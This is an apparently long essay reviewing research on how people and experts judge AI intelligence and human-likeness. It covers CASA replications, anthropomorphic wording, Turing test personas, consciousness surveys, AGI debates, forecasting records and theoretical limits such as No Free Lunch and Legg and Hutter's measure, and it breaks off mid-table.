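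The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and praised its own teaching as it marked their answers. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I". The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion, so if they treat computers the same way, they should give higher ratings on the machine that had taught them. The average rating was 5.6 on that machine and 4.5 on the other.

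Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. This contradicts the original theory, which held that the response was automatic and that experience would make no difference. Reeves and Nass had reasoned that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, and that a few decades of computing could not change them.

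Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new technology and stop once it becomes familiar. That would fit the three-factor theory, since people now know plenty about computers and can use that knowledge instead of their knowledge of humans. But the original result may also have been partly luck, because each group had only ten students. Heyselaar also mentions that participants today may have assumed all computers are connected and so been polite on both computers. The ratings are compatible with this, because both groups gave about the same score as the polite group in 1994. However, comparing Dutch participants in 2022 with Stanford students three decades earlier is a weak basis for choosing between these explanations.

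If Heyselaar is right about familiarity, people should also stop treating chatbots socially as they get used to them. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it as less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. The 2026 paper *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* holds that the theory still applies to chatbots, because they are new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. Someone could test the effect of familiarity by running the politeness experiment with a chatbot now and repeating it in ten years.

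### Human-like wording

Critics have long complained that words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" mislead the public about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on adults in the United States, 815 of whom passed a reading check. Most of them read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these readers got a version with human-like wording, and the other half got one with that wording edited out. For example, the first group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

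Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. For 12 of the 13 measures, the answers were a better fit for the hypothesis that the wording doesn't matter than for the hypothesis that it does. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

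The result is less clear for language models alone. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers. But the method could detect a change, since a separate group of 97 people who read articles warning of catastrophe afterwards thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

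The experiment did not measure how intelligent the systems seemed or whether participants thought they had minds; the closest it came was the comparison with doctors and teachers. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues in which human-like wording also made no difference to trust. Many participants had probably used a chatbot, and reading a few pages of carefully edited text may do little to change an impression formed in conversation. Hou and colleagues also leave open the possibility that human-like wording has an effect that builds up over years of reading about machines that think.

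### Visible competence

How a system presents its abilities might make it seem more intelligent, and so more human. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. About half of each group also saw a short rationale for the assistant's output. All the text was written in advance, so everyone in the same condition saw the same thing.

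Participants then rated the assistant on six scales, three of which measured different kinds of trust. The effects below are standardised, and 0 means no effect.

| Judgement | Effect of showing three functions instead of one | Effect of showing a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of abilities | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Intelligence | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Human-likeness | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trust in its good intentions | 0.04 | 0.15 |
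| Trust in its integrity | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Only the effect on breadth remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing twelve effects. Participants saw that the assistant could do more things, but did not reliably conclude that it was more intelligent, human-like or trustworthy. The cues were mild, though. A quarter of the participants shown a rationale said afterwards that there hadn't been one, and nobody talked with the assistant.

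Participants rated the assistant 3.84 out of 5 for intelligence but only 2.61 out of 7 for human-likeness, so they could find it fairly clever without finding it much like a person. Still, those who thought it more intelligent also tended to think it more human-like. Among people who rated its intelligence equally, those who saw it as more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests at heart, but hardly more likely to trust its ability or integrity. This suggests that anthropomorphism has more to do with whether people think an AI cares about them than with how competent they think it is. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so it is unclear from the ratings which impression came first.

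### Long explanations

An explanation may matter more when readers can't check the answer themselves. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People were too confident in the answers when they read the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, though the answers were no more accurate.

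People here are judging whether to trust a single answer. A long explanation could convince them without their forming any view about the model's general intelligence, let alone its mind. Their mistake still makes sense if they are applying what they know about humans. A person who can talk about a question at length has usually studied it, but a language model can produce several fluent paragraphs for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

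### Personas and the Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In some rounds, they instructed GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. In those rounds, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. They picked it much less often when it wasn't given this persona.

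The persona gave the model no new knowledge or skill, so the interrogators were responding to its manner. A shy young person who uses slang does not seem especially brilliant. Showing intelligence can even count against a machine in this game, since few people can answer questions on every subject. The experiment therefore measures whether a system seems human, which is separate from how intelligent it seems.

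Mistaking a machine for a person in a Turing test is also different from anthropomorphism in the usual sense. An interrogator who makes this mistake attributes a mind to something they believe is a person, while a chatbot user who attributes a mind to the chatbot knows it is a machine. Freire and colleagues note that Turing did not claim that being indistinguishable from a human logically guarantees thought.

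### Surveys about minds in AI

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 adults, chosen to be representative of the United States, and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues. The survey took place in May 2024. Respondents were told that a system has subjective experience if it experiences things "from a single point of view", for example by seeing, hearing or feeling pain. Some gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and all were asked how likely it was that there would never be one. The table shows the median answers.

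| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists already (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

In 2024, the typical member of the public was almost as doubtful about existing systems as the typical researcher. The averages were higher, at 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, because a minority in both groups gave much larger probabilities. Even a minority matters when many people use chatbots. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), a study of people who use chatbots for company and people who don't, notes that at least some users perceive consciousness in chatbots.

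Other respondents answered the question in reverse, naming the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The median year for 50% was 2050 in both groups. This version did not allow the answer "never", which may have made the dates too early.

Researchers and the public differed more over whether certain abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. If an AI did one of these jobs well, many members of the public would therefore have to take that as evidence that it has experiences, or else conclude that the job never required any.

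Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation did not mention consciousness, so the topic probably did not attract or deter people, but those who answered may still differ from those who didn't. The survey is also more than two years old, and the public has had much more experience with chatbots since. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers may depend on the wording too, because people seem more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain.

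Answers from the United States may not hold elsewhere. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Spatola and colleagues examined how people interpret scenes of humans with robots. Belief in spirits in nature and objects was associated with attributing thought but not emotion to the robots among East Asian participants, and emotion but not thought among Western participants.

### Moving the definition of human

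People can also react to AI by distinguishing themselves from it more sharply. In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) first found that participants regarded logic and language as shared with AI, and personality, morality and relationships as distinctively human.

In the main test, as described by Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, with half assigned to each topic. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

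The experiment suggests how a human standard can shift as machines improve. If people come to regard whatever machines can't yet do as the core of being human, a machine that masters language or logic will seem no more human than before. But the participants were rating humanity, so the experiment doesn't show that they thought any less of the AI.

This reaction may also depend on how new AI is to people. In a post for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use AI routinely have stopped feeling threatened by its advances. They also ask what will happen as machines acquire more of the attributes considered distinctively human.

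### Whether people mean it literally

In nearly all of these studies, people report their own judgements. A rating records what someone is willing to say in answer to a researcher's question, sometimes one they had never considered. It can miss reactions that people don't notice in themselves. If Nass and his colleagues were right, the students in 1994 would have denied that a computer has feelings, even while behaving as if it could be hurt.

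Everyday language is also an unreliable guide to what people believe about AI. Someone may say "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" only because it is a short way to report what appeared on the screen, even though the grammar makes ChatGPT a speaker. Mao and colleagues cite a study in which training changed how much people described AI in human terms, but not how human-like they rated it or how much they trusted it.

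The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a middle position, the "intentional stance", in which a person treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the most effective way to predict what it will do. For example, if a chatbot is asked about Paris, France, and starts describing Paris, Texas, a user might tell a colleague, "It thinks I'm asking about the other Paris." The colleague then knows what went wrong and how to rephrase the question, whether or not the user believes that the chatbot has thoughts.

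Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, reports that when people considered objects, the same parts of the brain were active as when they infer what other people are thinking. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". This is good evidence that people use the same mental processes for both, but not that they believe objects have minds. People also infer what characters in a novel are thinking, even though they know the characters don't exist.

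A better test of whether people hold a belief literally is whether it affects their other conclusions. Someone who really believed that a chatbot could suffer should hesitate to insult it. In the wording experiment, people who read the "think" version reached much the same conclusions about blame, control and jobs as people who read the neutral "mechanisms" version. The first group may have taken "think" as shorthand, or the second may have imagined a thinking machine anyway.

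## How researchers and forecasters judge AI

AI researchers know more than most users about how a language model works and what its developers trained it on, but ChatGPT still surprised many of them. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, compared its arrival to the sudden appearance of a space alien. Longtime AI researchers and ordinary people shared his astonishment, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Like users, researchers have to work out what a model can do from how it performs on particular tasks, and they can overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

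### Competence and performance

Psychologists separate competence from performance, a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success. Competence is its underlying capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well in an exam by cheating, without being competent, and panic can make a student who knows the material perform badly.

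Millière and Rathkopf argue that psychologists apply this distinction in both directions when they test people, but that researchers apply it to language models almost only in one. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, but they rarely consider what besides a lack of ability could explain a failure. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, adds that critics have used the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to the study of grammar. He thinks this may be premature, because models can learn grammatical structure even from about as much language as a child might plausibly encounter.

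In the most familiar cases of auxiliary oversight, a model fails because the test requires an extra skill. For example, Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better, and also measured directly which one each model assigned a higher probability. The direct method often made the models look more competent. Answering the question requires judging sentences on request, which a model can be unable to do even if it follows the grammar. Many fluent speakers of a language would also struggle to explain its rules.

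A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks", although neither the model nor the question had changed. The harness can similarly affect results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

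Sometimes the obstacle to good performance is inside the network. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model learning a type of addition. The model developed a general method, but for a while it still did badly on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method.

This reasoning is risky because a model's defenders can blame any failure on a side condition. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether a side condition really caused the failure. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs matched or beat the average person at puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires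 counting the positions of letters, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as a programming environment.

People also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, but they can look back at it as they go. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference in counting could explain the gap. Researchers can test this by letting a program do the counting. If the model then solves the puzzles, counting was the obstacle, but if it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell have a stronger case.

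### Practice before the test

The earlier example of nested grammar shows how much preparation can matter. In English, a verb has to match its subject even when other clauses come between them. In the invented sentence "The letters that the lawyer who the judges trust writes are long," the reader meets three subjects before the first verb and then has to match them in reverse order, "judges" with "trust," "lawyer" with "writes," and "letters" with "are."

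People did better than the models on difficult sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received any training. Once Lampinen gave the models a few examples, the gap disappeared, and the models even handled sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced. Without this test, the first result could have been taken as evidence that the models lacked something people have, perhaps a grasp of how one clause can sit inside another.

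The models may have learned the pattern from the examples instead of having the ability beforehand, but the same objection applies to the people, who may have learned something from their training. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people were better at these sentences, but it doesn't show whether the models handle them in the same way as people. Researchers who compare animal species face the same problem and try to give each species a fair version of the task.

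### Methods that no human uses

Mechanistic chauvinism, or dismissing a model's success because the model did not use the human method, can be built into a definition. If "understanding" is defined partly as something that living neurons do, then no silicon computer can understand anything, and no experiment could show otherwise. Millière and Rathkopf want to keep such questions open to evidence, so they would define an ability by the steps of the computation, regardless of the material that carries them out.

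The philosopher Cameron Buckner called a related habit in comparisons between species "anthropofabulation". It combines a definition based on humans with an exaggerated view of how well humans meet it. For instance, someone might say that a model cannot reason because it rejects a valid argument whose conclusion sounds false, although people often make the same mistake. Giving people the same test is a fairly simple remedy, though sometimes an expensive one. The medical exam study did this, and students got many questions wrong that the models answered correctly.

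### Assuming human traits

Researchers can also credit models with too much. De Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, criticises studies that attribute general human traits, such as morality or an understanding of language, to LLMs. According to ijyi's blog post *What can Age of Empires teach us about AI?*, De Wynter reviewed 315 computer science papers from the previous two years and found that 57% started by assuming that LLMs have human-like traits. This assumption can shape the test questions, the interpretation of the answers and even the hypothesis the experiment tries to reject. For example, researchers who find no anxiety in a model may still have assumed that its answers to an anxiety questionnaire mean what a person's would.

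To illustrate the point, de Wynter built and trained a perceptron, a very simple neural network that sorts inputs into two categories, inside the strategy game Age of Empires II. Goats carry its signals across the map. He also proves that the game is a universal computer, so with enough time and goats it could in principle carry out the same computation as an LLM and produce the same answers. Even if it did, few people would describe the map as anxious. De Wynter concludes that the human traits people see in a system depend partly on how it appears to them, so researchers need to state exactly what they are measuring.

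This does not show that LLMs lack human traits, and de Wynter says he takes no position on that. Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind could accept that the goats would have one too. The 57% figure measures how often researchers assume human traits, not how often their conclusions are wrong. Some researchers may also be using words like "understands" as shorthand, as ordinary users do.

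Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark examined the internal activity of Llama 2 and other models as the models processed place names. They could predict the places' latitude and longitude from this activity, and claimed that LLMs had learned literal maps of the world. The claim spread widely on social media, and they softened it in a revised version of the paper.

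In *Position*, a paper against unscientific claims about AGI, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) obtained a rough world map from an untrained neural network. They took the coordinates of places in countries from the top ten of football's world ranking, mixed them with random noise, and added many columns of meaningless numbers. They fed this data into a small network with random connections, then fitted a simple formula that turned the network's activity back into coordinates. When they applied the formula to places they had left out when fitting it, the results still roughly resembled a map.

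However, the untrained network had an advantage over Llama 2 because its input included noisy coordinates, while Llama 2 received names. Llama 2 must therefore have learned to connect names to locations from its training text, which Altmeyer and colleagues think very likely contained coordinates. Their experiment shows that finding a map inside a model is weak evidence of human-like understanding, but it does not show that the map in Llama 2 was there by chance.

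Altmeyer and colleagues give a similar example from economics. A standard statistical method can reduce the interest rates on US government bonds to two numbers, which closely follow the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Nobody concludes from this that the method understands the economy. They think people are readier to see understanding in an LLM because it is complicated and seems human, and because researchers and companies gain from impressive claims.

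### Whether human-level AI is already here

Researchers also disagree about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence overall. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, writes that they allow a system to make mistakes, be unable to do some tasks and work differently from a brain, and that they do not require it to be more intelligent than humans.

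Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. We infer that other people understand us from their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues would judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and ordinary conversation; expert ability, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that the best LLMs have reached the lower two levels, which is more than we ask of most people.

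The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that such an inference must account for everything we know about the system. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he compares the inference to recognising fruit. A quick look is usually enough in a grocery store, but not if you know many people have been making convincing fakes. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, and that engineers built LLMs, so the same conversation can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but weaker evidence in an LLM.

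Maudlin also describes an imaginary table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. It would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as giving the right answers, but a weaker one against LLMs, because the table might have to be larger than the visible universe. A model that answers new questions from a far smaller store of information must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin replies that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that large, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

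In *AI and the human mind*, a published reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disagrees with Chen and colleagues, who treat both people and machines as black boxes that an observer can judge only by their output. He argues that only the human mind is a black box, because we do not fully understand how it works and have no explanation for what people do other than intelligence. For LLMs we have another explanation, because we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if this mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

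Explaining how something works does not usually show that it isn't there, which is a problem for this standard. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. "Predicting text" also describes what an LLM's training rewards, but not which computations the model uses to predict well. Vannacci accepts that these computations are hard to retrace. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. We know much more about how LLMs are made than about how they produce a particular answer, so they are partly black boxes too.

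In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* comment's claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. A reader who rejects functionalism will probably reject the comment too, however well LLMs do on tests.

Other critics doubt that LLMs behave as intelligently as their test scores suggest. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train models on the tests or on similar material. They cite medical models that gave correct answers even when important information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

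They also cite a comparison of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to be less confident or to withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Rejecting the models' verdicts only because the models used different criteria would be mechanistic chauvinism. But overconfidence is a fault in any judge, human or not, and counting correct verdicts does not reveal it.

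The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' reply to the objection that LLMs make things up. They answer that people have false memories and often state them confidently. A reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends, which makes their mistakes easier to anticipate. The professor could therefore be more reliable than an LLM that makes just as many mistakes.

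Part of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues may be out of date. They described the proofs LLMs had found for open mathematical problems as mostly fast searches through existing techniques, but they wrote this before the summer, when OpenAI said it had solved ten major problems. Their objections about reliability outside tests do not depend on those results.

### Moving the bar

People who doubt that AI is intelligent are often accused of demanding something harder each time a machine passes a test. Chen and colleagues make a version of this accusation. In Johnson's account, they complain that industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which we require of an individual person.

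Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people who claim AGI has arrived have also moved the bar, by lowering it. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible ability across a wide range of environments, including new ones. For example, they cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. Some later definitions instead use benchmark results or the share of paid work a system can do.

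Both charges could be true, since different people have changed the standard in different directions. Changing it is sometimes fair. When a chess program that could do nothing else beat the world champion, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. The charge of unfairness is justified when people reject a test only because a machine has passed it.

Chen and colleagues face a similar complaint about their own standard. Daniel Story, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, notes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require control of a body. Chen and colleagues point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story agrees, but says the alien would still lack general intelligence as they define it. They could reply that their definition covers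 only cognitive tasks, but then the question is whether moving a body skilfully is a cognitive task. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on Chen and colleagues' comment, also criticises it for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, which some researchers deny.

A common objection is that LLMs need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who reached the same level in one. This is a good answer when judging what a system can do now, but not when judging how much it can learn, because a system that needs ten times as much experience for each new skill will learn fewer skills with the time and data available.

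### What forecasters expected

These arguments are difficult to settle because the two sides disagree about what would count as intelligence, but a forecast of a test score is easier to check. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on four benchmarks a year later. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, to be about 13%, but it was about 50%. They also underestimated progress on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, though by much less. They were nearly right about recognising actions in videos, and slightly too optimistic about how accurately image classifiers would label pictures altered to fool them.

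In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events, to forecast AI progress. The specialists gave an AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. One such result would not prove much, but both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks. The specialists came closer than the superforecasters, which suggests that expertise reduced the error.

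By contrast, some famous predictions about whole jobs were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, who had helped write an early program that proved logic theorems, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would probably do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new radiologists. Five years later, hospitals still depended on them. These two examples can't show how often experts were too optimistic, because people remember bold predictions that failed.

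Judging machines by what people find hard could explain why forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Competition mathematics is hard for people, so forecasters who did this would have expected machines to improve at it slowly. Proving theorems is also hard for people, so a program that could do it may have seemed close to doing everything else. But the benchmark forecasters may instead have extended a slow trend just before it sped up. A job also includes many tasks that no benchmark covers, so someone could predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about when a machine will be able to do the job.

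## Mathematical arguments about how general any system can be

A mathematical proof can cover every possible machine, not just the particular ones that tests and forecasts are about, as long as its assumptions hold for real brains and machines. Some researchers argue from such proofs that people can in principle understand anything, while others argue that no system, human or not, is general at all.

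### Universal computation

In 1936, Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules. Each rule sets what the machine writes in the square, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. A machine that adds 1 to a number in tally marks needs two rules. It moves right if the square has a mark, and it writes a mark and stops if the square is blank.

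Turing then designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other. Its tape holds the other machine's rules, followed by the input, and the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out. Ordinary computers do much the same when they run a new program without new circuits, although their memory is finite.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method, meaning any procedure that a person could follow mechanically with pencil and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. For example, it does not imply that a computer can imitate a brain, because it is about procedures people can follow, and people do not think by following written rules for their neurons.

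To reach a conclusion about brains, we also have to assume that what a brain does is computable. *Computation and the Brain* argues that a Turing machine can mimic the brain if some mathematical function, however complicated, describes how the brain's output depends on its input. This claim is slightly too broad, because the function must also be computable, and Turing proved that some well-defined functions aren't. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. *Computation and the Brain* describes the assumption as plausible because brains seem to work by cause and effect, though some philosophers and physicists reject it.

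If the assumption is true, a computer with enough memory is in principle at least as versatile as the brain. A person with unlimited paper is also a universal computer, so neither can be more versatile than the other in this sense. They can differ only in speed, memory and learning.

Those differences can be enormous. If a language model needs 100 billion multiplications to choose one word, a person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years to work out the same word. Limited memory also restricts what a system can compute. A system with ten bits of memory can be in only 1,024 different states, so after a long enough row of opening brackets, it can't track how many closing brackets should follow. Brains and real computers have far more memory, but it is still finite, so strictly speaking neither is universal without an endless supply of paper or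 disks.

Early AI researchers learned that a program can be general in principle but too slow to be useful. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun recalls the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. They reasoned that a program could solve any problem stated as a search, given a way to check the answers. But most interesting searches take too long. A program that checks a billion routes per second could find the shortest round trip through 10 cities in an instant by comparing all 181,440 routes, but it would need about two years for 20 cities and nearly 10 million years for 25. Better methods handle much longer lists by ruling out most routes without checking them, but someone has to find those methods first.

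### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we have with pencil and paper for centuries.

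Rees could answer that aliens might have special brain hardware that lets them grasp concepts we never will, however much speed and memory we add. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch argues that such hardware could only be another computer. If so, a universal computer could perform the same computations.

Deutsch also thinks that a true AI would be a universal explainer, so its understanding would not differ in kind from ours. If he is right, machines can match the range of human understanding but can never exceed it.

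The weak point is the step from computing to explaining. One reader of the post remembers knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten that they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child could then have carried out any computation, but would have had no idea what any of it was for and could not have worked it out again after forgetting it. Similarly, someone could spend 3,000 years calculating a language model's next word in a language they cannot read.

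A forum user called alanf defends Deutsch by pointing out that he treats universal explanation and universal computation as separate. On this defence, if people learn to write programs that are AGIs, speed and memory will not limit human understanding. This answers the kindergarten objection, but Turing's proof then no longer supports Deutsch's claim about explanation. Turing proved that a universal computer can run any program it is given, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanation, and no theorem shows that a mind able to find some explanations can find them all.

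*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that a human whose memory and processing were radically expanded by computers might be a different kind of intelligence, so what such a being could understand would tell us little about humans. A notebook hardly changes what kind of intelligence its owner has, but the objection is stronger when a computer does most of the work. For example, someone who spent a lifetime checking every line of a very long proof could be confident that the theorem is true without ever understanding why.

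### The No Free Lunch theorem

A system that can run any program still has to find the right one, and learning systems do this from examples. The "No Free Lunch" theorems are about how well any method of learning or searching can do across all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997.

A small example illustrates the main idea. A corridor has three doors, each locked or unlocked, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. Someone tries doors 1 and 2 and has to predict whether door 3 is locked. Mathematically, each arrangement is a function that assigns a yes or a no to every door, and the learner has seen two of the three answers. The table compares three rules for predicting the third.

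| Doors 1 and 2 | Door 3 could be | "Same as door 1" predicts | "Opposite of door 1" predicts | "Always locked" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, locked | Locked or unlocked | Locked | Unlocked | Locked |
| Locked, unlocked | Locked or unlocked | Locked | Unlocked | Locked |
| Unlocked, locked | Locked or unlocked | Unlocked | Locked | Locked |
| Unlocked, unlocked | Locked or unlocked | Unlocked | Locked | Locked |

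Each row covers two of the eight arrangements, and every rule is right in exactly one of those two, so every rule is right in four of the eight. A cleverer rule would do no better, because it also has to make one prediction per row.

Now suppose the caretaker always locks either all the doors or none. "Same as door 1" is always right, "Opposite of door 1" is always wrong, and "Always locked" is right half the time. The first rule does best because it fits the caretaker's habits.

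The theorem gives every possible function equal weight, so the examples a learner has seen give it no information about those it hasn't seen. In such a world, the fact that the sun has risen every day so far would be no reason to expect it to rise tomorrow. The real world is more regular. Physical laws stay the same, and nearby points in a scene tend to look alike, so some ways of learning work much better than others.

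LeCun cites these theorems when he tells Manyika that a completely general intelligence can never exist, since any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. That is a fair conclusion about all possible tasks, and it applies to brains as well as machines. But under the theorems, one system can still learn better than another at every task that anyone ever gives it, as "Same as door 1" does better than "Always locked" in the caretaker's building. The theorems therefore don't limit how far a machine could surpass people at the tasks people care about.

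In February 2026, LeCun developed the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The paper also puts the theorem in terms of energy: a system that spends its energy on a few tasks will beat one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. This is a separate argument, because the rules for predicting door 3 fail when the first two doors give no information about the third, however much energy is available.

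Goldfeder and colleagues note that training a system on several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and hurt when they compete. For example, learning to read takes time, but a student who can read learns history faster.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

If no system can be good at everything, a measure of generality has to give some tasks more weight than others. In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed giving more weight to simpler ones. They define an agent's intelligence as

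intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V.

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected score in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

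The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's definition needs a "reference machine", a particular universal computer on which to measure the programs. An invented example has only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest for the card game is 3 bits, which gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.125. On another machine, which has a built-in command for dealing cards, the weights are reversed.

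| Agent | Score in the maze | Score in the card game | Total if the maze has weight 0.5 | Total if the card game has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
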